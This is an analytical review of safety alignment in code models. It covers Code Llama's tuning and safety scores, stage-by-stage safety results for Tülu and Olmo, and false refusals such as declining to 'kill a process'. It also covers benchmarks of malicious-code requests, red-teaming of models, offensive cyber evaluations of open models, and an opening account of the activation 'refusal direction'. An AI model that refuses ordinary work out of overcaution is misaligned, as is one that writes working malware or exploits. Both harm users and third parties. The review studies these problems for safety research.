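Code Llama is one of the few code models whose developers ran the same safety tests before and after alignment. After tuning, it almost stopped producing toxic text. The effect on its coding ability is harder to judge, because one model size got worse at a standard coding test while another got much better.

### What Code Llama learned from Llama 2

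Meta made Code Llama - Instruct using data from its earlier RLHF work on Llama 2, its general-purpose chat model. It never ran RLHF on Code Llama itself. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) describe the dataset as a mix of thousands of example answers and millions of answers from rejection sampling, covering both helpfulness and safety. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model picks the one to train on.

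The instruction-tuning data contained few programming tasks, so the researchers made about 14,000 more. Llama 2 70B wrote interview-style questions, and Code Llama 7B wrote unit tests and ten solutions for each question. The researchers kept the first solution that passed the tests. They also mixed in some pretraining data (6% code and 2% natural language) so that the model wouldn't lose its general skills.

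Code Llama - Instruct therefore learned human preferences only indirectly. Its instruction tuning trained it to imitate answers chosen by a reward model, which was based on human judgements. Strictly speaking, it "has not been aligned with RLHF", just like StarChat.

### Toxic text and false claims

Rozière and colleagues tested toxicity with ToxiGen, a set of sentences, some implicitly hateful, that each mention one of 13 minority groups. A classifier counts how many of the model's continuations are toxic. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The score is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

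| Model | Type | Toxic on ToxiGen | True and informative on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (Python) 15.5B | code, base | 10.36% | 22.77% |
| Code Llama 34B | code, base | 17.62% | 34.64% |
| Code Llama - Instruct 34B | code, tuned | 0.00% | 47.37% |
| Llama 2 34B | general, base | 21.19% | 43.45% |
| Llama 2 Chat 34B | general, RLHF | 0.02% | 67.20% |
| MPT 7B | general, base | 22.32% | 29.13% |
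| MPT-instruct 7B | general, tuned | 16.33% | 29.99% |

Toxicity fell just as sharply in the smaller Code Llama models, from over 22% to under 0.1%. Truthfulness rose by about 13 percentage points at 34B but only by 4 to 5 points at 7B and 13B, and the tuned 34B model still scored much worse than Llama 2 Chat.

Instruction tuning alone doesn't eliminate toxic text. Two general-purpose instruction-tuned models still produced it, MPT-instruct in 16% of cases and Falcon-instruct in 8%. Code Llama's near-zero rate probably comes from the safety data it inherited, since Llama 2 Chat has almost the same rate.

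BigCode's tests left open whether training on code makes a general model less toxic. Comparing the Llama 2 and Code Llama base models helps answer this, because Code Llama began as Llama 2. After the extra training on code, toxicity fell by about 4 points at 13B and 34B and rose by about 1 point at 7B, so the effect looks small. StarCoder, which was not first trained on general web text, was the least toxic base model in the same test. But StarCoderBase and Code Llama were level in BigCode's own toxicity test, so the ranking of untuned models depends on the test.

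A third test measured how positive the models sounded when they continued Wikipedia sentences about groups of people and ideologies. Tuning raised the scores for nearly all of them. For the 7B model, the average score for sentences about fascism rose from about neutral (−0.014) to mildly positive (0.212), so a higher score is not obviously an improvement.

None of these tests involves asking a model to write a program. A model could score 0% on ToxiGen and still write keyloggers on request, and Meta used separate red-teaming to look for malicious code. The results show that tuning can nearly eliminate one kind of problematic output from a code model, abusive prose about minorities.

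### How much changes before preference training

Meta didn't publish safety scores from partway through Code Llama's tuning, but the Allen Institute for AI did for two families of general-purpose models. Both families went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The table combines results from *Tülu 3*, by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), and *Olmo 3* (2025). Higher scores mean safer models.

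| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Every model finished training with a lower safety score than it had after instruction tuning. Tülu 3's safety score averages six tests, two of which also reward the model for answering harmless requests, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models complied with more harmful requests.

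These figures leave out the base models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the Olmo 3 7B base model on harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer gave real help.

| Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
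| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Instruction tuning produced all of the improvement, and the later stages reversed a little of it. The later changes on SORRY-Bench are close to noise, since a second run of the same instruction-tuned checkpoint gave 3.9% instead of 3.0%. The increase on AILuminate is too large for noise to explain. A parallel version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering showed a similar pattern, with more unsafe answers at every stage.

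The base model's 39% doesn't mean that it refused the other 61%, because the judge counted any answer without substantive harmful content as safe, including nonsense. The Hausa model looked safe for the same reason. Latif and colleagues also prompted the base model with raw text but used a chat template for the later versions.

Du and colleagues report the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning came first and included safety data, so there was little left for DPO to fix. The results therefore don't show that preference training contributes nothing to safety. A fair test would apply DPO with safety data to a model that had learned no refusals.

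It's less obvious why DPO would make a model less safe. The amount of safety data doesn't seem to be the reason. Tice and colleagues, who copied Olmo 3's recipe, list 10,957 examples from a safety dataset called CoCoNot among 2.1 million for instruction tuning (about 0.5%), and 2,203 among 150,000 preference pairs (about 1.5%).

The other preference pairs are a more likely cause. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3's developers paired answers from a large Qwen3 model with answers from a tiny one and treated the large model's answers as better. They used the same general approach for the Instruct version. Such pairs train Olmo to resemble the large Qwen3 model, which could plausibly make Olmo less cautious. In the developers' own tests, the large model (with its reasoning switched off) scored 81.6 for safety, well below Olmo's 92.1 after instruction tuning.

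Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. One worry about code models is that rewarding them for passing tests might make them more willing to comply with any request. The version trained on code gave unsafe answers to 25.7% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 39.0% for the base model. On AILuminate the difference was smaller, 32.8% against 35.4%. These results show no sign that coding rewards make a model more compliant, although the change of prompt template could be hiding an effect. A version trained on general tasks did worse than the base model, giving unsafe answers to 55.7% of SORRY-Bench prompts.

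### The effect on coding scores

Rozière and colleagues tested coding with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and MBPP, a larger set of basic ones. The table shows the share of problems each Code Llama model solved on its first attempt.

| Size | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, Instruct | MBPP, base | MBPP, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| 13B | 36.0% | 42.7% | 47.0% | 49.4% |
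| 34B | 48.8% | 41.5% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| 70B | 53.0% | 67.8% | 62.4% | 62.2% |

The 34B model's drop on HumanEval, the usual example of alignment hurting a code model, amounts to 12 problems, and the same model improved on MBPP. With ten attempts per problem, the tuned model scored slightly higher than the base model on HumanEval (77.2% against 76.8%), so it could still solve the problems, but its first answer was less reliable.

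The large gain at 70B is also misleading, because Meta tuned that Instruct model from a version with extra Python training. That version had already scored 57.3% on HumanEval and 65.6% on MBPP. Compared with it, the Instruct model gained 10.5 points on HumanEval and lost 3.4 on MBPP.

Rozière and colleagues write that being "overly safe" can lower scores, and give the 34B result as an example. They also report that longer tuning tended to hurt coding because the dataset prioritised safety. Their observations are useful because they watched the training runs, but the published scores can't confirm them, because tuning introduced a chat format, general conversation, programming exercises and safety data all at once, and any of these could change a coding score. For example, when the researchers left out the programming exercises, the 13B model's score on a version of MBPP without worked examples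 fell from 40.2% to 20.4%. In another experiment, they tuned the 34B Python model on 15,000 instructions aimed at coding, and its HumanEval score rose from 53.7% to 62.2%.

Lambert and colleagues isolated the effect of safety data by instruction-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, twice and leaving out only the safety data the second time. Without it, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The HumanEval score (with ten attempts per problem) also fell, from 86.2 to 84.5, so the safety data evidently hadn't reduced coding performance. Most other skills barely changed, and the researchers described safety as "orthogonal" to them.

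*Follow the Gradient* (2026) traced which ordinary training examples weaken safety and removed them, rather than adding refusals. Attacks then succeeded less often on all four general-purpose models tested. For a Llama model, the MBPP score was 24.9 with the full data and 25.6 with the filtered data, a difference within the margin of error, and false refusals didn't increase.

Adding safety training at the end seems riskier. *Safety Tax* (2025) studies models that were safety-tuned in a separate round after learning to reason at length. Training on short refusals cut their harmfulness score by 59.6%, and training on refusals with reasoning cut it by 29.1%, but the models became worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* attributes this loss to doing one kind of training after the other, which would explain why mixing safety data into the main instruction tuning did so little damage to Tülu 3.

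Even a late round of safety training may do little harm to a model's abilities if it changes the model very little. Latif and colleagues tested this on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. At each step they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored their answers, and shifted the model towards the changes that had scored well while pulling it back towards its original weights. They used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved just one fewer of 200 maths problems. With a more standard reinforcement learning method and different data, it solved ten fewer and showed no clear safety gain. The first of these two studies of reasoning models used reasoning tests and the second only maths, so neither shows whether the same holds for code.

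Preference training can also improve coding when that is one of its aims. On LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, Olmo's 32B model rose from 35.4 after instruction tuning to 49.6 after DPO and 54.7 after reinforcement learning. The 7B model fell from 20.0 to 18.8 after DPO, then rose to 29.5 after reinforcement learning. These results give little evidence of a general "alignment tax" on coding.

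There is less evidence on models built for code. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) notes that researchers had hardly studied the trade-offs of aligning models for code generation. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes varying the share of safety data during instruction tuning of Mify-Coder, a small code model, and reports that the model met its safety aims without becoming less useful. Hugging Face, by contrast, claims that StarChat-β got better at coding without refusals, but gives no before-and-after scores.

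*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) compares aligned models with less-restricted copies of them. On ordinary coding tasks, two aligned Gemma models solved none, while their less-restricted copies did far better. The two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did equally badly. Excessive caution seems unlikely to explain why the aligned Gemma models failed every ordinary repair task, and the copies may differ from the originals in more than safety, so these results are poor evidence of how much refusals lower coding scores.

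### False refusals

Code Llama - Instruct refused when Meta's red-teamers asked "Can you tell me how to kill a process?", on the grounds that killing a process is "not a safe or ethical practice" and is not recommended in any operating system. When they asked "How do I kill a process?", it described the `kill` command and two related ones, with examples.

Both questions contain the word "kill", so the opening must also have affected how the model responded. Perhaps many harmful requests in Llama 2's safety data began with "Can you tell me how to", but Meta hasn't published that data. The red-teamers found only limited evidence of false refusals overall, and Rozière and colleagues don't give a rate.

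#### Ordinary programming and security work

False refusals of everyday programming requests now seem to be very rare. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding tasks that were either solvable or impossible, such as those that depend on something that doesn't exist. The models wrongly refused a solvable task only once in 1,547 trials, and 95% of their answers to these tasks were correct. Given an impossible task, they made up code 54% of the time and refused only 31% of the time.

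In security work, by contrast, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that three models refused 12.2% overall of 2,390 requests from an authorised competition in which teams defend computer systems. The rate was 19.5% for a model with a particular focus on safety, 10.2% for a frontier model and 6.6% for an open one.

Models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. The paper concludes that models use such keywords as a shortcut and confuse vocabulary with intent. This probably explains some of the refusals, but it can't explain most of them. If the two rates cover all the requests, only about one request in twenty contained a sensitive word, and roughly 250 of the 291 refusals came from requests without one.

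Training also may not be the cause of every refusal a user sees. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes coding agents whose test runs ended early because of a provider's safeguards. The most common cause was a cybersecurity message from Claude Opus 5 that pointed users to Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals. Claude Fable 5's message named separate classifiers for dual-use content. Changing the model's training wouldn't remove a block from a separate guard model.

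Two test sets measure false refusals in security-related coding more directly. The CyberSecEval set has 750 harmless prompts asking for code that could be mistaken for an attack tool. *PurpCode* adds XSCode, 589 harmless prompts that six graduate students picked from more than 3,000 candidates. To succeed on XSCode, a model has to answer and its code has to pass a security scan, so a model can't score well by carelessly helping with everything. The safety-trained PurpCode-32B answered more than 90% of prompts appropriately and did better than o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on both sets. A code model can therefore learn to refuse cyberattacks and still answer most harmless requests that resemble them.

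#### Reducing false refusals

Developers can train a model on harmless requests that look harmful, along with helpful answers. Lambert and colleagues found that contrasting prompts of this kind, such as those in CoCoNot, helped prevent false refusals in Tülu 3. A coding dataset could pair a request to kill a process on someone else's server with one to kill a frozen program on the user's own laptop. Developers can also change the share of safety data during training, as Mify-Coder's did to limit excessive refusals.

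For security requests, someone first has to decide which ones the model should answer. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the content of a request on five properties:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how technically complex the task is
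- how often legitimate users would ask for it

A request for a script that finds company accounts with leaked passwords contains a phrase that might trigger a keyword filter, but the script would help defenders, and legitimate administrators would often want it. A request for a script that logs into those accounts would rate differently on the same properties, even though the two requests use mostly the same words.

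The wording of refusals in the training data can also affect how often a model answers harmless requests. Kim and Kim's September 2026 study showed that Llama 3.1 8B answered more of them when its training refusals had no apology. They also tested where in the refusal the apology should go. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B, another general-purpose base model that they tuned. Each entry gives the figures for two test sets.

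| Wording of the safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
| Apology in the middle of the reason | 3%, 2% | 57%, 58% |
| Reason, then apology | 3%, 2% | 60%, 60% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 4%, 3% | 69%, 79% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 6%, 8% | 83%, 85% |

Moving the apology to the end helps reduce false refusals, even though the model still learns to apologise. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, but one that opens with the reason has to say something about the request first. If the reason also names the harmful act, such as counterfeiting money, the model can connect the refusal to something specific, and it is hard to give such a reason for refusing a harmless request like how to blow up a balloon.

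Dropping the apology didn't make the models noticeably easier to trick. On four tests that include disguised harmful requests, Mistral complied 15% of the time when trained on reasons alone and 16% when trained on apologies and reasons. For Llama, the figures were 20% and 21%. Combining this approach with methods that reduce false refusals while a model is running gave the fewest false refusals.

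However, the last row of the table shows that Mistral also answered 6% to 8% of plainly harmful requests instead of 0% to 1%. That might be acceptable for a coding assistant in exchange for answering 30 more out of every 100 harmless but alarming requests, since nearly all its users have legitimate requests. But Kim and Kim didn't use a coding benchmark, and a sensible-sounding reason may be harder to write for a port scanner than for counterfeiting.

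## Requests for malicious code

Researchers test whether a model would write malicious code, such as ransomware, by giving it a set of malicious programming requests and counting how many it refuses. Published refusal rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, partly because the requests differ greatly from test to test.

### How the tests work

A typical test gives the model a list of requests, such as "Write a program that records everything typed on my colleague's computer." A person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model then judges whether each response is a refusal. Some researchers also check whether the code runs or whether antivirus software recognises it as malware.

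The measured compliance rate depends heavily on what researchers count. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, refuses 30, responds to 20 with nonsense and writes malicious programs for the other 50, but only 20 of the programs run. Counting every response that isn't a refusal gives a compliance rate of 70%, which is too high because it includes the nonsense. The model wrote a malicious program for 50% of the requests and a working one for 20%.

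Real tests find similar gaps between accepting a request and producing working code. JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents, includes 182 requests from an older collection. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, the May 2026 review of thirteen prompt collections, seven models working as agents accepted 61% of these requests on average, but 27% of the requests led to code that ran from start to finish.

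Judge models also make mistakes. MalwareBench, another 2025 collection, used a judge model to decide whether each answer was a refusal and to rate its quality from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (fully working malicious code). On 300 answers that human experts also labeled, GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 67%. GPT-4o's agreement rose to about 90% when it only had to separate the bottom two quality levels from the top two. With judges this inaccurate, a gap of a few percentage points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

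### How the collections differ

The thirteen collections contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts each. Some developers wrote their prompts by hand, some generated them with language models, and one group worked from malicious repositories on GitHub. None published a standard measure of how often independent judges agreed on which answers were refusals.

Three well-known collections date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores describe models that companies have since replaced.

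| Collection | Requests | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, first release (2023) | 1,000 requests for help with ten kinds of cyberattack activity | 7 models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families | no overall refusal rate in the review |
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 requests to write, complete or translate malicious code | 11 models, including ChatGPT-4 | 28.71% refused |
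| RedCode (2024) | 4,050 risky operations to run and 160 malicious functions to write | 19 models working as agents | more capable models wrote more effective malware |

RMCBench's overall rate of 28.71% is an average of the two rates given earlier, 40.36% for requests in words and 11.52% for requests that started from existing code, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind. About 60% of the prompts must therefore have been in words. If the proportions had been reversed, the same models would have had an overall rate of about 23%.

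Writing a harmful request as code does not always make models less likely to refuse it. The RMCBench results suggest that models refuse less when a request arrives as code, but RedCode found that agents were more likely to reject a risky operation written as code than the same operation described in ordinary language. The tasks may explain the difference. RMCBench asks a model to continue or translate a program, whereas most of RedCode asks an agent to run something, and a command that deletes a system folder is easier to recognise when it is written as code.

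RedCode's 160 writing tasks closely resemble the keylogger comment discussed earlier. Each gives the agent a function's first line and a description of what the function should do. The researchers then submit the agent's code to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners. This test is stricter than asking a judge whether the code looks harmful, but like the scans of training data, it can miss new malware.

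Meta's CyberSecEval gradually shifted from testing what models would agree to do towards testing what they could do. The first release tested whether models would help with tasks such as gaining extra privileges on a computer or extracting data from it. The second added 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run the code it writes. The third, which focused on Llama 3 models, included a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows machine.

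A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. General-purpose chat models refused nearly all the plain requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts that mostly don't involve programming. On MalwareBench's 320 plain requests, 29 models refused an average of 60.93%. A third set, CIRCLE, contains requests for a chatbot to run code that uses up its own memory, disk space or processor time. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of these requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. CIRCLE's requests threaten the company running the chatbot rather than third parties, and safety training may have covered them less.

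The review doesn't pool the refusal rates, on the grounds that an average would be uninterpretable, which seems right. According to the review, the collections also contain few prompts about firmware, connected devices or supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a component that other software uses. A model could do well on all of these collections and still help with attacks they barely cover.

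### Code requests and knowledge requests

Some prompts about malicious software ask for code that a person can run ("Write a keylogger"), while others ask for knowledge ("Explain how a keylogger works"). Many prompt collections mix the two. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) combined prompts from eight collections and had five language models classify each one as a request for code or for knowledge. A prompt received a label if at least three of the models agreed on it. Of the 6,675 prompts, 4,748 asked for code, 1,923 asked for knowledge and 4 remained undecided.

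The share of prompts that ask for code varies widely between collections. All 473 RMCBench prompts asked for code, compared with 123 of AdvBench's 520. Young and Moody filtered CySecBench, the largest of the thirteen collections, for prompts phrased like requests for code and used 1,820 prompts from it. The judges still put 1,118 of those in the knowledge group.

A hypothetical model that refuses 40% of code requests and 95% of knowledge requests shows why this matters. The first three columns below contain real data, and the last follows from the hypothetical model's two refusal rates.

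| Collection | Code requests | Knowledge requests | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 40% |
| CySecBench (filtered) | 702 | 1,118 | 74% |
| AdvBench | 123 | 393 | 82% |

The model would look twice as safe on AdvBench as on RMCBench without behaving any differently.

The judges agreed fairly well. At least four of the five chose the same label for 95.0% of the prompts, and all five did for 76.9%. Young and Moody also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

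κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement between pairs of judges, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. P_o was 0.904 and κ was 0.767, which implies a P_e of about 0.59. On RMCBench alone, κ was slightly below zero even though P_o was 0.975, because almost every label was "code" and judges who chose labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed just as often.

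The sorting also seems to survive a change of most of the judges. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had sorted 3,133 of these prompts with a panel of five models, only one of which, Qwen3-Coder-Next, was also in the later panel. The two panels gave the same label 94.45% of the time. Still, both panels consisted of language models. (One judge's hosting provider blocked 123 of the prompts, apparently because of their content, although the task was only to sort them.)

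Of the 4,748 prompts labelled "code", 971 come from Scam2Prompt, a collection of ordinary-looking developer requests that have led models to include links to scam websites in their code. The user hasn't asked for anything malicious, so the model should write the program with a safe link rather than refuse. A benchmark that scored refusal as correct for all 4,748 prompts would wrongly penalise models for helping with about a fifth of them.

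#### Do coding models refuse code requests less often?

In their review, Young and Moody report their own finding that thirteen coding models refused almost all requests for harmful knowledge but far fewer requests for malicious code. The gap between a model's two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The review cites this result as unpublished, and no published version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

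The finding is plausible, because refusals learned from prose questions may not carry over to requests for code, but the comparison may be flawed. In the earlier version of their prompt collection, Young and Moody took all 388 knowledge requests for this study from AdvBench, whereas the code requests came from four collections. AdvBench is old, blunt and widely used, so models may refuse its prompts unusually often for reasons unrelated to code. Its knowledge requests also cover subjects such as fraud and weapons, not just the malware that the code requests ask for. Comparing only AdvBench's code and knowledge requests would avoid the first problem but leave little more than a hundred code requests. Without the full study, readers can't tell which comparison produced the 71.8-point gap, or whether any of the thirteen models were base models.

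### Dual-use requests

Before releasing Code Llama - Instruct in 2023, Meta held three red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The 25 participants were Meta employees, including experts in malware development and offensive security. The model refused to help write ransomware, but it agreed to write a script that encrypts all the files in a user's home directory.

It is hard to call the second answer a mistake, because someone about to send a laptop for repair might want exactly that script. It differs from ransomware mainly in whose files it encrypts and who keeps the key, and neither has to appear in the code. If one in 500 people who ask for the script intends to extort someone, refusing them all would turn away 499 legitimate users to inconvenience one criminal, who could use ordinary encryption software instead.

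A simple compliance rate can't score such a request fairly. If the benchmark's developers label it malicious, a model loses points for helping legitimate users, and if they leave it out, the score covers only requests with openly stated malicious intent. Anthropic's tests of its coding agent avoid some of this problem by reporting results for malicious requests separately from those for legitimate and dual-use ones.

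Meta also compared Code Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo on requests that the red-teamers had written to obtain malicious code. It scored the answers with the safety reward model from Llama 2, which tended to rate Code Llama's answers safer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Code Llama, unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, was trained on Llama 2 answers that a reward model had selected, so its training data probably reflected preferences similar to those used to score it.

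#### The red-teamers' doubts, and what has changed

Some of Meta's red-teamers doubted in 2023 that malicious code from language models was much of a threat. One wrote that "producing source code isn't the actual gap". Another said that scripts and finished malware were already available on public websites and hacking forums, and that advanced malware was beyond the models of the time. This person also expected antivirus software to catch the models' code easily if someone used it unchanged. These red-teamers did see some risk, mainly that a model could help an unskilled attacker improve a script through repeated attempts.

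The availability argument still holds for simple programs. A basic keylogger is no harder to find than it was in 2023, so a model that writes one adds little to what a search engine provides. Many benchmark prompts ask for similarly simple programs.

The point about ability is out of date. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, while leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Four closed models had completed the entire attack in earlier tests, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it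 and gave it initial access.

The red-teamers may therefore have been right that writing malware wasn't the main obstacle for attackers. But models can now do much of the work that did hold attackers back, such as finding a flaw, turning it into a working exploit and moving from one machine to the next, so refusing that work matters more than refusing to write a keylogger.

Refusing requests for malicious code is also harder to do well, because defenders need help with the same work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards, citing potential misuse in areas such as cybersecurity (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The safeguards send queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic expected them to catch some harmless requests but to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic allowed all users to look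 for vulnerabilities in source code but continued to block some other borderline work.

Anthropic still sets different limits for different users of its newest model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has the stronger safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Checking who the user is gives Anthropic information that the request for an encryption script didn't contain.

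### Willingness and ability

A low rate of successful attacks can mean that a model refuses or that it fails. In simplified form,

P(working malware) = (1 − refusal rate) × P(the code works | the model doesn't refuse)

Suppose a small model refuses 5% of requests for malware and succeeds at 20% of the rest, while a large one refuses 80% and succeeds at 95% of the rest. Both produce working malware for 19% of requests. If neither refused, the small model would do so for 20% of requests and the large one for 95%.

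Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured refusals in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an instruction-tuned code model. They asked each model to rewrite safe Python programs with an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. They tested each model three times on each of 20 web applications from one collection and 50 shorter programs from another. The table gives the refusal rates of the models as released.

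| Model size | Web applications | Shorter programs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 73% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 100% |

The 3-billion-parameter model hardly ever refused, and the largest model refused every request. Neither result shows whether the model could write the code it was asked for.

The middle model refused most of the requests involving web applications and almost none of the others, although the instruction was essentially the same. Carleo and colleagues suggest that longer programs with more places to attack look more like the harmful examples in safety training. The content might also matter, since one of the web applications handled registration and login, and sabotaging a login page is more obviously harmful than weakening a function that looks up a file. Someone who tested only the shorter programs would have concluded that the model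 almost never refuses.

These requests are also dual-use. Carleo and colleagues wanted flawed programs for a defensive purpose, training software that detects vulnerabilities. From their point of view, the largest model's 100% was a complete failure to help, though it would have been a perfect score on a benchmark of malicious requests.

RedCode found that when stronger models such as GPT-4 complied, they wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful programs. A small drop in compliance from one generation of models to the next may therefore not reduce total harm, if the harmful programs they still write are much more effective.

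Developers can make code models refuse malicious requests more often without reducing their ordinary coding ability. The 2025 paper on MOCHA, a collection of malicious coding requests, also describes training on 10,084 prompts. According to the review, this training improved refusal rates by up to 32.4% on other groups' tests and preserved scores on two standard coding benchmarks. The result supports the earlier evidence from general-purpose models that training on safety data need not make a model worse at programming.

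### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

The latest closed coding agents refuse most openly malicious requests. In the developers' tests described earlier, Mythos 5.1 refused about 90% of them and codex-1 refused 97%. Each company wrote its own tests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's models also show the trade-off with false refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Mythos 5.1 differs from Opus 5 in the same way, but by less. A model that became more likely to refuse any request would change in this direction too, so refusing more malicious requests doesn't necessarily mean a model is better at telling them from legitimate ones.

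Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5 in Claude Code, but Anthropic found in an automated audit of the models' general behaviour that it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily. It was also more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. Such claims are common in security work, where an attack can be a legitimate test if the system's owner has permitted it. A set of clearly malicious requests may not show how a model responds to a user with a plausible story.

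Government evaluators have found weaker safeguards in some open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out offensive operations "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article doesn't give a refusal rate for requests with an openly criminal purpose, so the result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Exploit tests can also have a legitimate purpose, so helping with them isn't always wrong.

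CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, as mixed. It puts the model's cyber abilities at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2, scoring 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development.

In 2025, CAISI tested models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The models responded to 94% of malicious prompts, compared with 8% for US models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. These figures come from attempts to defeat the models' safeguards, so they don't show how often the models comply with plain requests. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's best model was far less capable than the best US model, with the largest gap in software engineering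 and cyber tasks.

Open models' limited ability used to offer some protection when they failed to refuse. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still trail the best closed models, but they are good enough at cyberattacks that it matters when they fail to refuse.

### Base models in these tests

None of these results clearly comes from a base model. Anthropic, OpenAI and the government evaluators tested models that companies had prepared for users. Carleo and colleagues call their unmodified models "Base", but those models had already been instruction-tuned.

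MalwareBench is the most likely exception. Its 29 models include StarCoder and CodeGen, names that often refer to base models, but the review doesn't specify the versions or list separate refusal rates for them. Another collection, MCGTest, was used with models from the Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 families. That project was mainly about watermarking malicious code to make it traceable, and refusals were only a side observation.

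A proper test would be fairly easy to run with existing materials. RedCode's 160 function openings suit a base model because they don't need a chat template, and MalwareBench's quality scale would separate working malware from irrelevant text. A researcher could give the openings to StarCoderBase and an instruction-tuned version of it, score the outputs on the scale, and report refusals, harmful programs and nonsense separately.

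## How far alignment reaches inside the model and across tasks

A model that alignment has trained to refuse requests for a password stealer may have lost the ability to write one, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it on request. The difference matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can look for a way around its refusals. The evidence, nearly all of it from general-purpose chat models, suggests that models keep the ability, and that refusals learned in conversation often don't carry over when a model acts through tools.

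### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Arditi and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. They ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average activation for harmful instructions) − (average activation for harmless instructions)

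This gave one candidate for r at each layer for each template token between the instruction and the answer. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

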